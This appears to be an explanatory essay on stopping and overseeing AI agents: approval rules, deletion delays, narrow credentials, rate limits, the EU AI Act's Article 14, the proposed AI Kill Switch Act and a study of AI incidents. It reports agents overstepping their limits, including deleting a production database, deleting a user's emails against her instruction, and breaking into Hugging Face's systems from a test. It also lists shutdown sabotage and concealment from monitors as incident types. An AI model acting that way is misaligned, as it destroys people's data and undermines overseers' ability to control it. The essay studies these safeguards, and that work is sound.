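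To keep the number of approvals low, the software must identify which actions are hard to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use into five levels of reversibility. The level can depend on the details of a request as well as the tool. They applied their approval rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack led to a harmful action that the researchers could identify, and the rules required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule, based on whether an action only reads data or changes it, caught 18 of the 29.

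The rules added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, or about one in every 134. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take three minutes in total. Still, with only 29 attacks, the true share of missed actions could plausibly be as high as 10 percent.

The classification itself takes more work. Many tools come labeled as destructive or not, but these labels disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A reviewer with AI help checked 148 of the ratings and chose the same level as the draft for only 75. If experts disagree about half the time, a company can't safely leave the classification to whoever installs the tool.

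A required confirmation also breaks programs meant to run unattended. Railway's customers use direct requests in scripts that set up and remove test systems many times a day. Requiring approval only for volumes that hold live data would let most of these scripts keep running unattended, if someone has labeled the volumes correctly.

And an approval helps only if the reviewer recognizes the danger, which Anthropic's testers rarely did.

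### Delays and recoverable deletion

Railway responded mainly by giving direct deletion requests the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its website. The data stays in place during that time, and the customer can cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast."

This delay would have worked well for PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost the full two days to undo it. The delay also doesn't require the agent or a reviewer to judge the deletion beforehand.

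But a delay works like a kill switch, because the deletion goes ahead if nobody objects. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. A week would be safer for data that people don't use every day. An alert to the owner would help too, as long as the agent cannot read and delete it.

Keeping deleted data costs money. A company whose agents create and delete 500 gigabytes of test data a day would have to store an extra 1,000 gigabytes under a 48-hour rule. Keeping data can also be harmful when someone urgently needs to erase it, as with passwords an employee uploaded by mistake. Those cases need a faster route, which should require a person's approval.

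For other actions, a much shorter delay may be enough. If an email program holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it, a supervisor who needs 12 seconds to notice a bad message and stop the agent has time to do so. But urgent messages, such as login codes and replies that someone is waiting for, also go out 30 seconds late.

Another approach is to save, before each action, whatever is needed to reverse it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, every tool has one part that saves this information, one that takes the action, and one that can restore the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its structure and contents.

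Copying a 500-gigabyte database at 200 megabytes per second takes about 42 minutes. CoAgent also discards the copy once the agent's session is complete, so the copy does not help someone who discovers the mistake the next day. Emails and payments cannot be reversed once sent, so CoAgent holds them back until the other agents whose work they might depend on have finished.

Recovery tends to cover less than people expect. After the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer accidentally deleted data by running a command inside a database and asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply in the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that this situation was very different because nobody had deleted the volume. The 48-hour delay would not have applied either.

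Backups can also fail. In October 2026, an unsupervised agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, and the backup did not work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A company that relies on backups should therefore practice restoring its data, which takes staff time.

Restoring data also does not undo what happened in the meantime. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who restores a file on their own computer after a faulty version has already gone out to customers. It recommends more review before actions that are harder to repair. This matters for always-on agents because *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that the ability to reverse an agent's past decisions was the rarest capability it examined. Reversing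 effects outside the system, such as payments, was rarer still.

### Narrower permissions

Yue asked for suggestions, which an agent can make with permission only to read email. With only that permission, it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it forgot her instruction. After approving the suggestions, she could have given it a second permission to carry them out. Separating the two permissions is probably the best safeguard for her case, though it adds a step each time the agent moves from advising to acting.

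A permission can also rule out only the worst outcome. gmcli, a small program for managing Gmail, requests a permission that lets it move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. An agent using it could still trash the wrong messages, but the owner would have 30 days to restore them.

PocketOS's credential gave access to everything in its Railway account. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower credentials existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point. A credential limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But apart from the permissions for third-party apps, the types that Abdelwahab lists restrict only where a credential works, so one created for managing domains could still have deleted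 the volumes within its reach.

Narrow permissions take effort to set up and maintain. A company with five environments and four kinds of task might need 20 credentials instead of one, and its agents will sometimes stop because they lack a permission they legitimately need. A tired developer may then issue a broad credential to get the work done, and leave it in a file where another agent can find it.

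### Limits on rate and number

By the formulas, if Yue's email software had a rate limit of one deletion every five seconds, the attentive supervisor in the example would lose two or three emails instead of 60. A robot arm's reduced speed protects its operator in the same way. But clearing 5,000 old emails under the email limit would take almost seven hours, compared with about 17 minutes at five a second.

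A limit on the total number of deletions works even if nobody is watching. If the software had stopped after 50 deletions and waited for Yue to approve the next 50, she could have lost at most 50 emails, however fast the agent worked. Clearing 5,000 emails would take about 100 approvals, though, and she would probably soon stop reading the requests. A limit that starts at 50 and rises after she has checked a few batches would be less tedious, but it would allow more damage if the agent went wrong later, as Yue's did after weeks of good results.

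The limit has to count emails, not requests. Even a limit of one request a day would not have protected PocketOS.

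## What the law requires about stopping AI systems

Some laws already require a person to keep confirming that a machine may run. The US mower rule requires the operator to keep a hand on the bar, and UN Regulation 171 requires a car to stop if its driver ignores the warnings for long enough. No general rule of this kind covers AI agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. None of the binding rules it describes requires an AI system to stop when a person fails to confirm that it may continue. Most of these rules require only that someone be able to intervene, as with a kill switch.

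### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed rules on stopping AI systems. It covers high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into products such as medical devices. Most coding and email agents probably fall outside it, but it would cover an agent that screened job applicants.

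According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
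- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The stop button in Article 14 is a kill switch. Nothing in the article requires the system to pause if the overseer leaves. The article does require oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a provider could comply by using a dead man's switch, which might be the best choice for some systems.

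The AI Act does not define a safe state. A system that ranks job applicants can probably stop safely at any point, but an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave them in a mess. Perez adds that the result depends on which part of an agent someone stops. If the provider stops the model from producing text, the software around it may still carry out instructions the model has already given. If the user cuts off one tool, the agent may find another way to do the same thing.

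The wording on automation bias is weak because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual. Even experts become complacent, so a warning is unlikely to help much.

Article 26(5) separately requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to monitor it and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The duty to suspend begins only when the deployer notices a problem. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled in some circumstances, but Perez points out that none of them has the power to press the stop button.

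### Two people for each identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

This requirement is the closest Article 14 comes to continuous sign-off, because if no one responds, nothing happens to the person in the picture. But it governs what the deployer does with a match, and the software can keep scanning faces in the meantime.

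Two reviewers help most if their mistakes are unrelated. If each catches a share d of false matches, together they catch

1 − (1 − d)²

If each reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, two reviewers working independently would catch 84 percent. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the pair would still catch only 60 percent, so the law's requirement for separate checks matters.

The rule has a large exception. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can do great harm, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

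### The postponed dates

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. Its requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, six days earlier, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
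- **August 2, 2028**, for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers

### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of the 40 documents: the EU AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled a required label on AI-generated content.

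In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with measures such as suspending or recalling the system, and lets the authorities require the same. In both countries, someone must first recognize the danger.

The figure of seven out of 40 slightly understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the 40 are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and another nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, most of them voluntary. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and does not claim that the list is complete. The ratio is less informative than the finding that no law sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

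### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law written for AI gives officials the power to stop a running system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that would create this power. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets two main conditions: its AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud prices, and the company earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering the system to others.

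The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work to an earlier version. This is sensible, because a company that can only shut everything down has a strong reason to hesitate. The department would have to account for the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

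An emergency order would require a "covered incident," which the bill defines as any of the following outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
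- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last category is broad. Lawyers could argue, for example, about whether the agent that erased PocketOS's database was pursuing an unintended goal.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and tell users where practicable. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

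The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company earning $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, and the company might choose to pay it for a while. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

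Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others. The testing exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents reached the open internet, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to coverage. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before the disclosure, so its sponsors probably did not write it with this breach in mind. Extending the bill to cover such cases would be worthwhile, since a company's most capable agents may be the ones it is still testing.

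In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. In September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Senator John Kennedy was planning his own kill switch bill, but Congress had no timetable for voting on it. Democrats will control both chambers next year. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation, though AI is one of the few areas with support from both parties.

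### A power to stop and a duty to stop

Suppose a company's AI system begins hiding its actions from a monitor on March 1. The company finds out on March 3 and reports it on March 18, the last day the bill allows. The Secretary orders a shutdown on March 20. Unless the company shuts it down sooner, the system runs for 19 days after the problem begins, long enough to take more than 1.6 million actions at one per second.

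Suppose the law instead let the system run only while an official renewed its authorization every 24 hours. An official who heard about the problem on March 3 could refuse the next renewal, and the system would have to stop within a day. If the official fell ill and nobody took over, the system would also have to stop.

The bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred, so a system that merely looks dangerous keeps running. A renewal rule would instead require the company to persuade the official that the system should continue. This difference could matter a great deal when evidence is incomplete, as it often would be if a system were concealing what it did.

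A renewal rule also reduces the need for a company to act against its own interests. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use even a simple kill switch, because shutting down is costly and may help their competitors.

But a renewal rule would have the same weaknesses as chip licenses. Officials might renew a license without checking, and an outage could interrupt it. Perez notes that the value of such licenses depends on who makes the renewal decision and what evidence they have.

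A California bill, the PAUSE Act, combined the two approaches. A companion chatbot would have had to stop conversing if a user twice expressed a credible crisis within 72 hours, and it could not have resumed until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided to allow it. The moderator could have been the company's own employee. The bill did not become law. One drawback was that someone in distress might have found the silence upsetting.

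OpenAI has a similar internal rule. According to Axios, when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they are still unsure, they must therefore pause it, but this depends on a person acting. OpenAI says it wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

Perez proposes that emergency stop orders lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. This would protect companies from forgotten or unjustified orders, but it would also let the agent start again if officials did nothing.

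### What happened in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the method, Perez had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 separately, using the same written instructions. The models answered three main questions:

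1. Was AI central to the harm? This removed 187 incidents and left 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. If nothing did, could something have stopped it, and what was missing?

Perez resolved disagreements with a set of rules and decided the hard cases personally.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it, such as a company withdrawing a product or an agency grounding an aircraft. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

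In 632 of the 972 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. But for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with limited supervision, technology was usually missing (30 of 35).

Those 35 are only part of the story. Perez classed 120 incidents as agentic and found that something stopped the system in 32 percent of them. The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

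| Outcome in agentic incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 38 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 47 |
| The technology for a stop was missing | 30 |
| The legal authority for a stop was missing | 5 |
| Total | 120 |

In the most common outcome, then, someone could have stopped the system but did not. A requirement to build a stop button would not have helped in those 47 incidents. A dead man's switch might have helped in any where nobody was paying attention, but not where someone was present and saw no reason to let go of the switch.

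These figures are limited evidence about software agents. Of the 30 incidents with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Perez also warns that ratings of how autonomous a system was are among the least reliable in the study, and that it is sometimes hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one.

The 80 percent figure has limits too. The database collects things that went wrong, so an agent that someone stopped in time may never appear in it. Some harms also end before anyone could react. In one incident, a security robot bumped into a child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as no stop because the harm was already over.

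In about 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. A reader who thinks platforms lack the technology to screen such content would classify many of those cases as technical problems instead.

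### Should the law require human oversight?

Perez reports that the researcher Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that they lend legitimacy to these systems on the strength of a human check that people cannot perform. The argument goes like this:

1. A government would hesitate to use a flawed system alone.
2. It adds a person to catch the system's mistakes, and the system becomes acceptable.
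3. The person misses most of the mistakes.
4. The government now uses a flawed system that it might otherwise have rejected.

Managers on the Sydney railway relied on the dead man's pedal and so saw less need for careful heart checks on drivers. The person signing off may also take the blame. Perez cites the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs responsibility for a system without really controlling it.

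Green's argument is convincing where a regulator approves a system because a person will be watching it, but less convincing as a reason to drop the duty altogether. Without it, companies and governments would probably still use many of the same systems, and the people affected would lose even an imperfect check. The ability to stop a system is also useful in its own right, as it would have been for Summer Yue.

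How well people oversee a system also depends on the task. The people in Yan's experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, so lawmakers who treat both kinds of oversight as equally good will overestimate one of them.

A better approach is to keep the duty but count oversight as a safeguard only to the extent that tests show it works. Suppose a system makes ten harmful mistakes a month and a regulator will tolerate one. The overseers would have to catch 90 percent. If tests show that they catch half, five mistakes a month get through, and the company needs other protections, such as limits on what the system can do.

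*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards bodies are developing guidance for testing compliance with Article 14. An inspector could easily check that a stop button exists and that the manual mentions automation bias. Measuring whether people catch mistakes takes much more work. If an overseer catches every planted mistake, it takes 29 of them to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 90 percent, because

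0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

For someone who reviews 200 actions a day, a test that plants one mistake in every 100 actions would take about 15 working days, while one that plants a mistake in every 1,000 would take 145. The first test is faster, but it may make mistakes more common than they are in real work, and people find common problems more easily. A company could therefore pass it with overseers who would catch a smaller share of mistakes in their ordinary work.

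The results also depend on whom the company tests. Article 14 places most of its requirements on the provider, which might test rested volunteers in a quiet room. The deployer's staff may be tired and busy with other work, so the deployer should repeat the test under its usual conditions. If an overseer later missed a harmful mistake, the results would help show whether the person had been careless or had been given an impossible task.
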